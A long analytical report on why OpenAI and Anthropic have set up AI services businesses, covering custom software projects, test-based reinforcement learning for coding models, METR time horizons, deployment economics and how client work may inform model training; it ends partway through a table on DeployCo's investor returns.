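# Why AI companies sell services such as custom software development, and how that work could supply training data

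## How custom software is made and how coding models are trained

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, sell access to those models, and some have begun to sell engineering services as well. In May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a company that builds AI systems inside client organisations. These are services businesses, which clients pay to design, build and maintain software, not only to license a product. The work brings in revenue and also produces records of what clients asked for, what engineers built and what later broke. Those records could in principle help train the next model. How much they could help depends on how a software project runs and how a model learns to write code.

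### A software project from first meeting to maintenance

Custom software is software that a supplier writes for one client. In a hypothetical case, a regional insurer receives claims by telephone, email and web form, and its clerks retype each one into an old policy database. The insurer hires a supplier to build a claims-intake system that will record each claim once, check that the policy covers it and send it to the right adjuster, the employee who decides what the insurer pays. The contract covers a six-month build and then maintenance, which will involve about 400 code changes a year.

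The supplier's engineers spend the first weeks finding out what the client needs. The head of claims wants "faster intake", and the brief contains little else. The engineers learn the details by sitting with the clerks. After a storm, clerks put a shared code on every claim from the same district, because the insurer's reinsurance contract treats those losses as one event. Clerks also accept claims from customers who have missed a premium, provided the loss happened within 30 days of the due date. The most senior clerk knows this second rule, but nobody has written it down.

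A specification turns such findings into statements precise enough to build from and check against. The clerk's rule becomes "the system accepts a claim if the loss occurred no more than 30 days after an unpaid premium fell due". Other wishes are harder to state precisely. The head of claims wants screens that a new clerk will find easy, and the specification can set a maximum number of clicks or an hour of training, but these limits only approximate ease of use.

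During the build, engineers write the code in small changes and keep it in a repository, a store that holds every earlier version. Colleagues usually review a change before it is added. The engineers also write automated tests, short programs that run one piece of the system and compare the result with the expected one. One test checks that the system accepts a claim for a loss 29 days after a missed payment, and another checks that it refuses a claim for a loss at 31 days. Many teams work in short cycles, showing the client their progress every week or two and revising the specification as they go, so the stages overlap.

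At acceptance, the client decides whether it has received what it ordered. The insurer's clerks run a sample of last year's claims through the new system and write down whatever looks wrong. The supplier fixes some of these and argues that others are new requests, for which the insurer should pay extra. Once the insurer signs off, the supplier puts the system into use, perhaps one branch at a time and with the option of returning to the old database.

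Maintenance comes next and is usually the longest stage. Four hundred changes a year is one or two every working day. Some fix faults, and others respond to a new regulation, a new insurance product or an update to outside software that the system relies on. The engineers who make these changes often didn't write the original code. The quality of the build shows most clearly at this stage, in how long an ordinary change takes and how often it breaks something else.

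### How a model learns to write code

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the numbers to make the fragment that came next more likely. The text includes a lot of program code, so by the end of this phase the model can plausibly continue a half-written program. Post-training then makes the model useful for tasks. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) follows the usual order, in which the model first imitates worked examples, called supervised fine-tuning, and then goes through reinforcement learning.

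In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding, the model works in a training environment, a simulated computer that holds a copy of a repository and a description of a problem with it. The model reads and edits files, runs commands, and submits its edits, which engineers call a patch. The environment then runs tests that the model has not seen.

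This method suits software because programs can be run and give the same answer each time. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, says this is why rewards can be based on tests, on coverage (how much of the code the tests exercise) and on records of a program's execution. The survey still counts reward design among the field's central difficulties, and a small calculation shows why.

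There are two obvious ways to turn test results into a reward. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the all-or-nothing version as the standard recipe: r = 1 if the patch passes every test, and r = 0 otherwise. *SWE-Master* (2026), a recipe for training coding agents, uses exactly this rule. The alternative gives partial credit:

r = tests passed / total tests

Suppose the insurer's system wrongly refuses claims from customers who are within their 30-day grace period, and somebody has turned the repair into a training task with 20 hidden tests. Two of the tests fail at first and check the requested repair. The other 18 already pass and are meant to catch a patch that breaks something else. The model makes four attempts. The last column of the table uses a scoring method that Xu and colleagues propose.

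| Attempt | Repair tests passed (of 2) | Older tests passed (of 18) | All-or-nothing reward | Share of tests passed | CodeLift score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no useful change | 0 | 18 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| B: half the repair | 1 | 18 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C: full repair, but damages other functions | 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| D: full repair, no damage | 2 | 18 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Training depends on identifying which attempts were better than the model's usual work. One common method takes each attempt's reward and subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. Under the all-or-nothing rule, D gets 1 − 0 = 1, and A, B and C each get 0 − 1/3, or about −0.33. The procedure therefore discourages C, which did the requested repair, as strongly as A, which did nothing. If the model had never produced D, all the rewards and differences would be zero and the model would learn nothing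 from the task, which happens often with hard tasks.

Partial credit removes the zeros but creates a worse problem. C now scores 0.85 and A scores 0.90, so the model scores higher by leaving the code alone than by fixing the fault but breaking three older tests. Xu and colleagues attribute this to ordinary test suites having far more tests of existing functions than of the requested change. They also find that a function with a hundred trivial tests counts a hundred times as much as a function with one demanding test, and that easy tests generally outweigh hard ones.

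Their remedy keeps the tests but changes the weights. Tests with the same pattern of passes and failures across the attempts count as one group, and each group's weight depends on the share of distinct attempts that fail it. In the insurer's case, the 15 older tests that every attempt passes get no weight. The three tests that C broke share a quarter of the weight, the easier repair test gets another quarter, and the harder one gets half. C then ranks above A and B, as most engineers would want, but still below D.

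Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open model of moderate size, with each kind of reward and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The model solved 26.0% of them in a single attempt before this training, 34.6% after training with the all-or-nothing reward, and 38.3% with the reweighted reward. When the reward was simply the share of tests passed, performance collapsed early in training. On 266 issues from a harder set, where a repair typically touches several files, the reweighted reward raised the model's score from 12.2% to 20.2%, but a rival weighting scheme reached 19.5%. The advantage of this particular formula is therefore less certain than the general finding that reinforcement learning from tests works and that small choices about how to count the tests affect how well it works. The experiment doesn't show whether the rewards would rank the same way for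 the much larger models of the frontier labs.

Training also requires a good deal of supporting engineering. In *SWE-Master*, the model sometimes kept writing and rewriting its own tests early in training without ever submitting a patch, so the researchers added a mechanism that forces a submission. They also excluded every attempt in which the simulated computer had failed to start, since counting those attempts would have penalized the model for a failure it didn't cause.

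### What a test suite leaves ungraded

All of this assumes that the tests are a fair stand-in for good work. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu argued in their essay *How to fully automate software engineering* (May 2025) that the tests are not a fair stand-in for much of an engineer's job. All three work at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments.

They set out to explain why the models of that time beat most human engineers on narrow coding tasks but could not do an engineer's job. Reinforcement learning, they wrote, produces models that are very good at what they have practised and much weaker at anything else, which they blamed on a shortage of the right data rather than on the algorithms. They proposed training models first on data from professionals at work, then by reinforcement learning in far richer environments. The human examples come first because a model that always fails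 earns no useful reward, as when every attempt in the insurer example scores zero. The environments of 2025 were much simpler than a real office. A simulated version of the messaging tool Slack might have no search function, and most environments did not allow more than two parties to work together.

Even with better simulation, someone must still work out how to grade the attempts automatically. Erdil and colleagues considered this easy when a comprehensive test suite already existed. They thought it far harder to judge whether a model had followed open-ended instructions from a customer with no full specification in mind, whether its code would be easy to maintain, and whether it had avoided "trapdoor decisions", which are hard to reverse.

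The insurer's project contains all of these. A model that followed the brief literally and delivered faster intake could pass every test derived from the brief and still leave out the shared code for storm claims, because nobody had yet mentioned storms. Since tests check the code against the specification, they don't help anyone find out whether the specification is right.

The tests also fail to measure maintainability, though for a different reason. Two patches could both fix the grace-period bug, one by storing the figure 30 in a single place and the other by copying it into eleven. Both would pass all 20 tests and earn a reward of 1. If the insurer later extended the period to 45 days, an engineer could update the first version in a few minutes, but would have to search the second for every copy, with a fair chance of missing one.

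Some design decisions are hard to reverse. Suppose the builders attach each claim to exactly one policy number. This works when the insurer accepts the software, but a year later the insurer starts selling buildings and contents cover as separate policies, and a burst pipe now falls under both. By then, thousands of stored claims and every monthly report depend on each claim having only one policy number.

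About six weeks later, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) wrote in *Sweatshop data is over* that coding tools fell short when people used them to build or maintain complex software, because the tools had been "rewarded mainly for producing code that satisfies simple test cases".

Neither essay reports an experiment, and Mechanize had a commercial interest, since its declared aim was to end the shortage of realistic training environments. The description of what models could do is also out of date. In May 2025 Erdil and colleagues wrote that models only assisted human engineers, who had to keep them on "a very short leash". Neither the commercial interest nor the date affects the point about grading, which is that a test can check only what its author thought of and is run as soon as the patch arrives.

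One reply is that much of the ungraded work becomes gradable once somebody states what is required. The rule about days of grace became two tests after a clerk mentioned it. That seems right for rules, and it makes the conversation with the clerk valuable. It helps less with maintainability, where the evidence appears months later, and researchers have since experimented with rewards based on more than tests. The essay also overreaches in claiming that, without a way to grade these parts of the work, nobody can know whether an AI could act as a fully independent engineer. An experienced engineer can form a sound opinion by reading the code or watching the system for a year. But training requires a very large number of attempts, and such judgements are too slow and expensive to repeat for all of them.

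### Where models stood in November 2026

Since those essays appeared, models have improved very fast at work that a machine can check. The best-known measure is the "50% time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, defines it as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025. Citing the news outlet The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models,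 including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

The speed of the trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for a model, so the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

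Models do less well in METR's tests on work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and the METR staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 are what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". METR has only a few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

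This is roughly the pattern one would expect from the Mechanize argument, and other evidence fits it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a machine can easily verify an answer. It found no speed-up on another measure, which gives models no external tools and has not been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. This does not prove that machine grading caused the speed-up, because the labs also chose to concentrate on programming and mathematics.

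METR's judgement tasks concern AI research, however, and designing an evaluation is quite different from interviewing an insurer's clerks. Figures from ordinary work inside the labs are closer to the insurer's case. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. Newsroom America adds that people interpret this gap in different ways. Faisal cites a calculation by the investor Ramez Naam from internal data of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam found that if a model must succeed 80% of the time, the time horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher. These figures are not comparable with METR's 50% time horizon, which allows the model to fail half the time. The insurer has one or two changes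 going into a live system every working day, so a 50% success rate would be of little use without an engineer to catch the failures.

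## Deciding whether to sell services as well as models

If a model's work on a live system still needs an engineer to catch its mistakes, that engineer can come from the client, from a systems integrator (a firm such as Accenture that installs and connects other companies' technology), or from the frontier lab itself, for a fee. OpenAI and Anthropic now use all three arrangements. They have publicly given some of their reasons for selling services, and investors and journalists have inferred others.

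### Getting clients from a trial to daily use

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that clients need help putting AI to use. In *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), Anthropic wrote on 4 May that community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems could benefit from AI but lack the resources to set up and run advanced systems themselves. A week later OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo, which employs forward deployed engineers to work inside a client's organisation and build a system there. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that customers "need help going from pilot to production" (The Next Web, *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield*), that is, from a trial with a few users to a system people depend on for their daily work.

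In a 2026 survey by the consultancy Deloitte with 3,235 respondents, which the website stateofai.pages.dev relays, only a quarter of organisations had put 40% or more of their AI pilots into production. OpenAI's work for the bank Morgan Stanley in 2023 suggests that most of the time goes into testing and adjusting a tool after its core works. Colin Jarvis, who leads OpenAI's in-house forward deployed engineers, described the project in an interview that the software vendor ZenML summarises in *Forward Deployed Engineering for Enterprise LLM Deployments* (2025). The engineers built a tool that finds answers for financial advisers in the bank's research reports. Its core worked within six to eight weeks, but the team spent another four months on pilots, measurement and adjustment before the advisers trusted it. In the end 98% of them adopted it, and use of the research reports tripled.

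A stalled pilot doesn't always need more engineers, however. Some pilots stop because the system wouldn't have saved enough money, and counting pilots in a survey doesn't distinguish these from the ones that stopped for lack of skill. In The Decoder's *OpenAI's deployment chief on Codex growth*, a journalist pressed Arnaud Fournier, DeployCo's chief technology officer, for a general formula for the return on an AI project, and he didn't have one. He said much of what was then going into production had started only six to twelve months earlier, so the full benefit would take time to measure.

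### The BBVA credit-risk tool

The Spanish bank BBVA had spent several months building an AI application to analyse credit risk, but its accuracy was below 60%. An OpenAI engineer then showed the team a different design, which included a set of AI agents whose only task was to check the output of other agents, and accuracy rose to 80%. This account comes from Fran Martínez López, BBVA's head of risk transformation. The Wall Street Journal reported it on 31 July 2026, and *Full Push for Enterprise AI Deployment!* (Wallstreetcn, 2026) relayed the report the same day.

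The figure is more credible because it comes from the client rather than the supplier, but BBVA is also an investor in DeployCo and so has some interest in its success. The tool was still wrong one time in five, and the report doesn't explain what "accuracy" measured. It could be the share of credit judgements that matched an analyst's, or the share of facts that the tool extracted correctly from a company's accounts, which would be a very different achievement.

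The engineer's share of the gain is also unclear. Fournier told The Decoder that OpenAI's system for BBVA improved sharply between GPT-5.0 and GPT-5.5, after engineers had reported weaknesses to the research team. If this was the same tool, part of the gain came from a newer model that any systems integrator could have used. BBVA's own team might also have achieved the same result with a few more months. Still, the case makes it plausible that specialists can improve a system a lot by working on its harness, meaning the instructions, tools and checks around the model.

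Fournier also described how BBVA's request changed. The bank first wanted to automate the writing of credit documents, which it did once a year. OpenAI's engineers proposed a system that would reassess credit risk every week or every day, so the bank could see its exposure soon after a war or a shipping crisis began. A supplier that only sells access to a model would rarely take part in such a discussion.

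### What a successful project is worth to the lab

For a lab, the fee for a project may matter less than the model use that follows. In June 2026, the investment firm Activant Capital argued in *Forward Deployed Lock-In* that a lab's services only need to break even. Its example was an engineer who costs $400,000 a year in total and brings in a hypothetical $5m or more of annual model use. Activant put the lab's margin on that use at 50–70%. An independent services firm doesn't earn money from model use, so it must make its profit on the work itself.

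Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab offers to build the insurer's claims system for $2m and expects to spend $1.6m. The project succeeds if the clerks end up using the system every day. The system then calls the lab's model for each incoming claim, and the insurer pays $600,000 a year for this over three years. At a margin of 60%, that use is worth 3 × $600,000 × 0.6 = $1.08m to the lab. If the project fails, the insurer still pays for the work but buys no model use. The lab's own engineers succeed 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a partner firm, which would also keep the project fee.

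| Who does the work | Lab's profit on the project | Chance of success | Lab's expected profit on model use | Lab's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, on budget | $0.4m | 80% | $0.864m | $1.264m |
| Partner | none | 50% | $0.54m | $0.54m |
| Lab, over budget | −$0.4m | 80% | $0.864m | $0.464m |

On budget, the lab earns more than twice as much by doing the work itself. If it loses $0.4m on the project, the partner route wins. The difference between the two routes is:

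lab's advantage = profit on the project + (0.8 − 0.5) × $1.08m = profit on the project + $0.324m

The lab can therefore lose up to $324,000 on the work without being worse off overall. The loss would reach that amount if the project cost $2.324m, which is 45% over budget.

Some published figures suggest the assumptions about model revenue are a little generous. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts OpenAI's gross margin at 33% and its retention of business customers at 88%. The margin includes the cost of serving hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, so the margin on a paying insurer should be higher. At 33%, three years of model use would be worth $594,000, and the lab could lose only about $178,000 on the project before a partner became the better choice. Retention matters less, because losing 12% of clients after each year would reduce the original $1.08m only to about $0.96m.

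The calculation depends most on the gap between 80% and 50%, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of it. OpenAI gives one reason to expect a gap, saying that DeployCo's engineers know what the next models will be able to do and can build for them. Fournier said of the big consultancies that "it's hard to keep up with the technology". But according to Wallstreetcn, Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that the labs lack direct access to boards and top executives and can't advise them in depth on changing a business. If the insurer's project fails because managers never reorganised the clerks' work, better knowledge of the model won't have helped. OpenAI replied to Chandrasekaran's criticism that it often talks to boards about changing their businesses.

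The calculation also assumes that the insurer would have bought nothing without the project. That is doubtful for large clients, which often use the lab's products already. In a separate agreement, OpenAI is extending ChatGPT Enterprise to all 120,000 BBVA employees, ten times the earlier number. An account of that size is worth sending engineers for, but OpenAI can't attribute all of it to the credit tool.

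Activant Capital suspects that the labs also want to become hard to remove before rival models become interchangeable. A developer's small program that calls a lab's model is easy to replace when the contract ends. Replacing the model costs far more if the lab's engineers have spent 18 months writing custom code into the client's main processes. Activant Capital infers this motive from the labs' behavior, and it invests in technology companies that may compete with them. OpenAI's stated aim of building "durable systems" is compatible with the motive, but any competent engineer would have the same aim.

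### Investors' companies and consultants' fees

Both labs set up their new businesses with private equity firms, which buy companies, try to make them more valuable and resell them. OpenAI wrote that DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company*, the private equity firms agreed to offer the companies they own as customers. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, described these companies as a ready-made sales channel, especially the mid-sized ones without their own AI specialists.

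The owners have their own reason to cooperate. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a finding that 85% of buyers now consider a company's AI-enabled finance functions when they value it, so an owner who neglects AI may get a lower price when selling the company. An owner can arrange the first meeting and press for a budget, which saves the lab months of selling, but this doesn't get the clerks to use the system. The introductions also cost money, because OpenAI reportedly promised DeployCo's outside investors a minimum return of 17.5% (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

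The private equity channel seems more useful for finding early clients than as a lasting source of them. Anthropic's venture, now called Ode, has about 160 engineers. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ode plans to sell far beyond the private equity world. Anthropic still chose to repeat the arrangement, agreeing in October with the London private equity firm Hg to create a similar company for Europe, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Hg Form Company to Embed AI Engineers in European Enterprises* (2026).

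Journalists and investors have put more emphasis on the fees that now go to consultants. Lichtenberg writes that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software. Peter McGoohan, a partner at DeployCo's lead investor TPG, expects the market for AI services to reach "hundreds of billions of dollars". Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) describes the labs' move as a bet that helping customers use AI will matter as much as building the models.

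The fees look like a weak reason for a lab to act now. The six-to-one ratio covers services of every kind, and much of that work has nothing to do with AI. Lichtenberg also expects the Anthropic venture to charge a fraction of what the largest consultancies do, so it would collect only that fraction of the old fees on any work it won. The fees are also small compared with the labs' main business. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that revenue rose to $16.3bn from $1.16bn a year earlier. If each of Ode's 160 engineers brought in $1m of fees a year, the total would be $80m in six months, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic would have to share the profit with the other owners.

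Jarvis has said that OpenAI doesn't want to depend on such fees. In the ZenML summary, he describes the work as a bet on future product revenue and on research, so his team is free to refuse lucrative projects that would teach it little. He had seen consulting firms try to become product companies and fail because they couldn't give up the income from services.

### Scarce engineers and work that does not repeat

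Consulting income is hard to give up because it arrives at once, but it grows only as fast as the staff. A lab can serve another million requests to its model by running more computers, but it has to hire another ten teams to serve another ten insurers. *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) cites data from the job site Indeed showing that postings for forward-deployed engineers rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025. Their pay now exceeds $188,000, according to *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). Jon Gray, the president of Blackstone, which co-founded Anthropic's venture, called the shortage of such engineers one of the most significant bottlenecks to business use of AI. The shortage gives clients a good reason to want the service, but it also makes the service expensive to provide.

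OpenAI's in-house team grew from two engineers at the start of 2025 to about 140 by August 2026, when DeployCo had about 200 people, Jarvis said in *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026). Jarvis's teams usually place one to five engineers with a client for several months to several years. If DeployCo worked the same way and all 200 people were engineers, it could serve 40 to 200 clients at a time. DeployCo's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, and over a million businesses use OpenAI's products.

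The labs will still depend on partners to serve almost all of these clients, and partners may resent the competition. Suppose 100 insurers want a claims system and the lab has engineers for four. On the figures above, the lab gains 4 × $0.724m, or about $2.9m, by doing those four projects itself. Each project that an offended partner takes to a rival lab costs it $0.54m, so losing six of the other 96 would cancel the gain. Both labs have tried to avoid this. Anthropic wrote that integrators still lead its work with the largest companies, and its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that demand was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". OpenAI took on consultancies as investors, and in August it agreed to train IBM consultants (Greiner, 2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*).

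The other difficulty is that much of the work differs from client to client. The insurer's shared code for storm claims and its days of grace are no use to a hospital, and perhaps not to the next insurer. Jarvis hopes that about 20% of the first project of a given kind will be reusable, and that two or three more projects will raise this to 50%. At that point OpenAI would hand the system to the part of its business that sells at scale. If reused parts cost nothing to adapt, the $1.6m claims system would cost $1.28m the second time and $0.8m by about the fourth. If the price stayed at $2m, the profit per project would rise from $0.4m to $1.2m. But reused parts always need some adapting, and a client that knew the system was half built would ask for a discount. Jarvis said that OpenAI was "very much at the start of that journey" with most of its product ideas.

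### Palantir as a precedent

People who think the work can become repeatable usually point to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025) notes that the forward deployed engineer role originated at Palantir, and that until 2016 the company had more of them than ordinary software engineers. Activant Capital describes their work as a way of discovering products. Palantir installed Gotham, an earlier product, in hundreds of organisations and accepted losses on the labour. It then turned the recurring solutions into a general platform called Foundry. *Your Vendor Is Your Competitor*, by the investors behind Aspiring for Intelligence, credits this cycle with a 137% rise in Palantir's US commercial revenue in a year.

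That probably gives the engineers too much credit, since demand for AI was rising everywhere at the time. Palantir is also one of the companies that succeeded. The consulting firms that Jarvis watched get stuck had similar ambitions, but people seldom cite them as precedents.

Activant Capital calls the comparison with Palantir "half right" for another reason. Palantir needed its field engineers to find out what the product should be, whereas the labs already have a product, and their engineers create demand for it. The labs' position is safer than Palantir's was, because a project that yields nothing reusable can still pay for itself through model use. For the same reason, the labs are under less pressure to make the work repeatable.

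OpenAI's history suggests that its engineers do discover products through client work, though slowly. In 2023 they built a customer-service system for the payments company Klarna, which had more than 400 policies for handling requests. Writing the model's instructions for each policy by hand would have taken far too long, so the engineers wrote instructions with blanks that the system could fill in. They also gave each type of request its own evaluation set, a fixed collection of test cases with a way to score them. This took the system from 20 policies to more than 400. OpenAI turned the method into a framework called Swarm, which its engineers extended for a T-Mobile job they considered ten times more complex. Swarm later became the Agent SDK, a toolkit OpenAI offers to all developers.

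Jarvis admits that OpenAI made Swarm public partly because few people inside the company were interested in it. For much of 2024 the company was focused on consumers. Field engineers can learn a great deal that never reaches a product if nobody at headquarters has the time and incentive to use it. Jarvis's team also tried starting with ChatGPT features that looked useful for businesses and searching for clients with a matching problem, but this usually failed. By contrast, almost every project that began with close study of one client's problem produced something other clients could use.

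Other large suppliers have drawn similar conclusions. Amazon's cloud business is putting $1bn into an organisation that will place thousands of engineers with customers, according to TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*. This shows how widely the industry has accepted the idea of selling services, but it is weak evidence that doing so is profitable, because a company may also invest for fear of losing clients to competitors.

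### What the labs say they learn

In its launch announcement for DeployCo, OpenAI wrote that the partnership will help both companies "learn faster, generalize the most effective solution patterns" and take the lessons to more organisations. A "solution pattern" most naturally means a way of building something, such as BBVA's use of agents to check other agents. Anthropic made no similar statement in its announcement, but Axios reported that the company's venture would develop deployment "templates" for use across different firms. Neither company said in its announcement that client data will train models.

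OpenAI has said elsewhere that field work improves its models as well as its products. One of its job advertisements, *Forward Deployed Engineer*, lists "eval-driven feedback that changes product and model roadmaps" as a measure of success. The Gulf Times quotes Matt Weaver, an OpenAI engineering manager, as saying that feedback from a bank that tried GPT-5 before its release "was incorporated to improve the model". Jarvis's team chooses some projects, in fields such as semiconductors and the life sciences, mainly because the problems are hard and progress on them should improve the models in general.

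Jarvis gave Ojstersek the example of a client in Japan that is moving old software to newer technology. The engineers noticed that the model kept making the same simple mistakes. They told the researchers that the task was translating COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, into the more modern Java, and added, "We need more training data around these examples." Fournier likewise says that when engineers find that a model reads documents badly, the research team acquires data and improves the model. The researchers learn from the client's project which data to look for, and they can get it elsewhere.

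OpenAI's own staff therefore support the view that better training data is a motive for selling services, but only in the sense that field engineers find out what kind of data is missing. Their statements don't support the claim that OpenAI entered services to train on its clients' records. Asked about this directly, Fournier said that OpenAI trains on a customer's data only if the customer explicitly requests it, and that the project then becomes a research partnership. He said there are very few of these partnerships, and each goes through a long regulatory review on both sides. In August, Jarvis said that OpenAI intends to keep its in-house team fairly small and use it to gather insights for product and research, while DeployCo, which is meant to grow, exists to solve customers' problems.

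## Choosing how to set up the services business

A lab that wants to build working systems for many clients and pass lessons from that work to its researchers has to decide who employs the engineers. It can hire them itself, put them in a company it controls, share a standalone venture with investors, take a stake in the businesses that need the work, or leave the work to consultancies. OpenAI has tried four of these arrangements and Anthropic three. The choice affects how fast the lab can add staff, how much of its own money it risks, and how easily what engineers learn from clients reaches the people who train the models.

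### An in-house team

Engineers employed by the lab itself have the most direct access to its researchers. OpenAI's job advertisement *Manager, Forward Deployed Engineering* describes a team that works closely with the company's product, research and sales staff. OpenAI alone decides which clients the team takes on and when it stops working for them, because no outside shareholder has a claim on the fees.

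Two ZenML summaries of the same interview with Jarvis differ by a year on when the team grew. In one, the team grew from 2 engineers to 52 during 2025. The other, *Forward Deployed Engineering*, places the growth in 2024, with 39 engineers on the day of the interview and 52 planned for the end of the year. The 2025 date is almost certainly correct, because in both summaries OpenAI approved the expansion only after it turned back to business customers in late 2024, and Jarvis told Ojstersek that the team had two engineers at the start of 2025. OpenAI therefore had 39 of these engineers at some point in 2025 and, if hiring went to plan, about 50 by the end of the year.

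For a team of this size, finding engineers is harder than paying them. The roughly 140 people on the team in August 2026 would cost $56m a year at the $400,000 per engineer that Activant Capital assumes. Jarvis counts these jobs among the hardest to fill.

The team takes on problems that are new to the client and leaves once the solution works, handing the system to the client's engineers or to a partner. This keeps the team's scarce engineers on hard problems. But at the insurer, they would leave before most of the 400 yearly code changes began. The engineers with the best access to OpenAI's researchers would then learn little about how well their design held up during maintenance, unless they arranged for their successors to report back.

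Anthropic also has its own forward deployed engineers. They try to keep ownership of the software they design and license it to the client, and some companies have refused these terms, according to Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), an automated French summary of The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results*. The terms make sense for a lab that hopes to reuse the software. A client that would rather own its system can go to Ode, the venture Anthropic shares with investors.

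### A company the lab controls

A company can build a services team faster by buying a consulting firm than by hiring people one at a time. DeployCo got about 150 engineers and deployment specialists at once when it bought Tomoro, a consulting firm whose clients include Tesco and Virgin Atlantic.

Outside investors fund such purchases. OpenAI launched DeployCo with more than $4bn of initial investment and 19 partners, including investment firms, consultancies and systems integrators. The investors valued the company at $10bn before their investment, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026) reported almost exactly the same terms two months earlier. If the $4bn bought ordinary shares at that price, the outside investors would own 4/14 of the company, or about 29%.

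OpenAI has control regardless of its exact share because it holds super-voting shares, which carry more votes than the others, according to The Next Web. The same outlet reports that OpenAI put in $500m with an option to add $1bn. The private equity investors have seats on the board, according to Capacity, so they can question OpenAI's decisions but probably can't overrule them.

DeployCo has weaker ties to the researchers than the in-house team does, because most of DeployCo's engineers came from firms that OpenAI bought and have few contacts in the lab. OpenAI is trying to compensate by temporarily lending DeployCo some in-house engineers, and DeployCo's Fournier co-founded the in-house team.

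Reports of DeployCo's size don't quite agree. In July it agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would add "hundreds" of engineers, according to *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* (Dina, 2026). A month later Jarvis put DeployCo's total staff at about 200. DeployCo already had 150 people from Tomoro, so hundreds more should have taken it well past 200. Jarvis probably left Northslope out, because the purchase still needed regulatory clearance in July.

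DeployCo has published few results. At the end of July it was still choosing its first clients and favoured companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time, according to Wallstreetcn. The in-house programme produced BBVA's credit-risk tool, so the bank's gain in accuracy is weak evidence of how well DeployCo's engineers perform. No client count or revenue figure for DeployCo seems to be public.

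A client also gives up some choice of model. OpenAI describes the engineers' job as connecting OpenAI models to the client's data, tools and processes. If the insurer later found that another lab's model read claims just as well for half the price, DeployCo probably wouldn't recommend switching.

### What OpenAI promised DeployCo's investors

OpenAI did not mention a guaranteed return when it announced DeployCo, so the terms come from news reports. Axios reported that investors get "a guaranteed minimum 17.5% return" and that their profits are capped. The Next Web, relying on a Reuters report, said OpenAI guarantees the private equity firms 17.5% a year for five years and must cover any shortfall.

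Neither outlet reported how high the cap is, when the money is due, or how it compounds. These details make a difference of billions of dollars. The reports also differ on when the investors pay. OpenAI said DeployCo would launch with more than $4bn, but The Next Web reported that the investors would contribute roughly that sum over five years.

| Possible meaning of the promise | Gain owed on $4bn after five years |
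|---|---|
| 17.5% in total | $0.70bn |
| 17.5% a year, without compounding | $3.50bn |
| 17.5% a year, compounding | $4.96bn |
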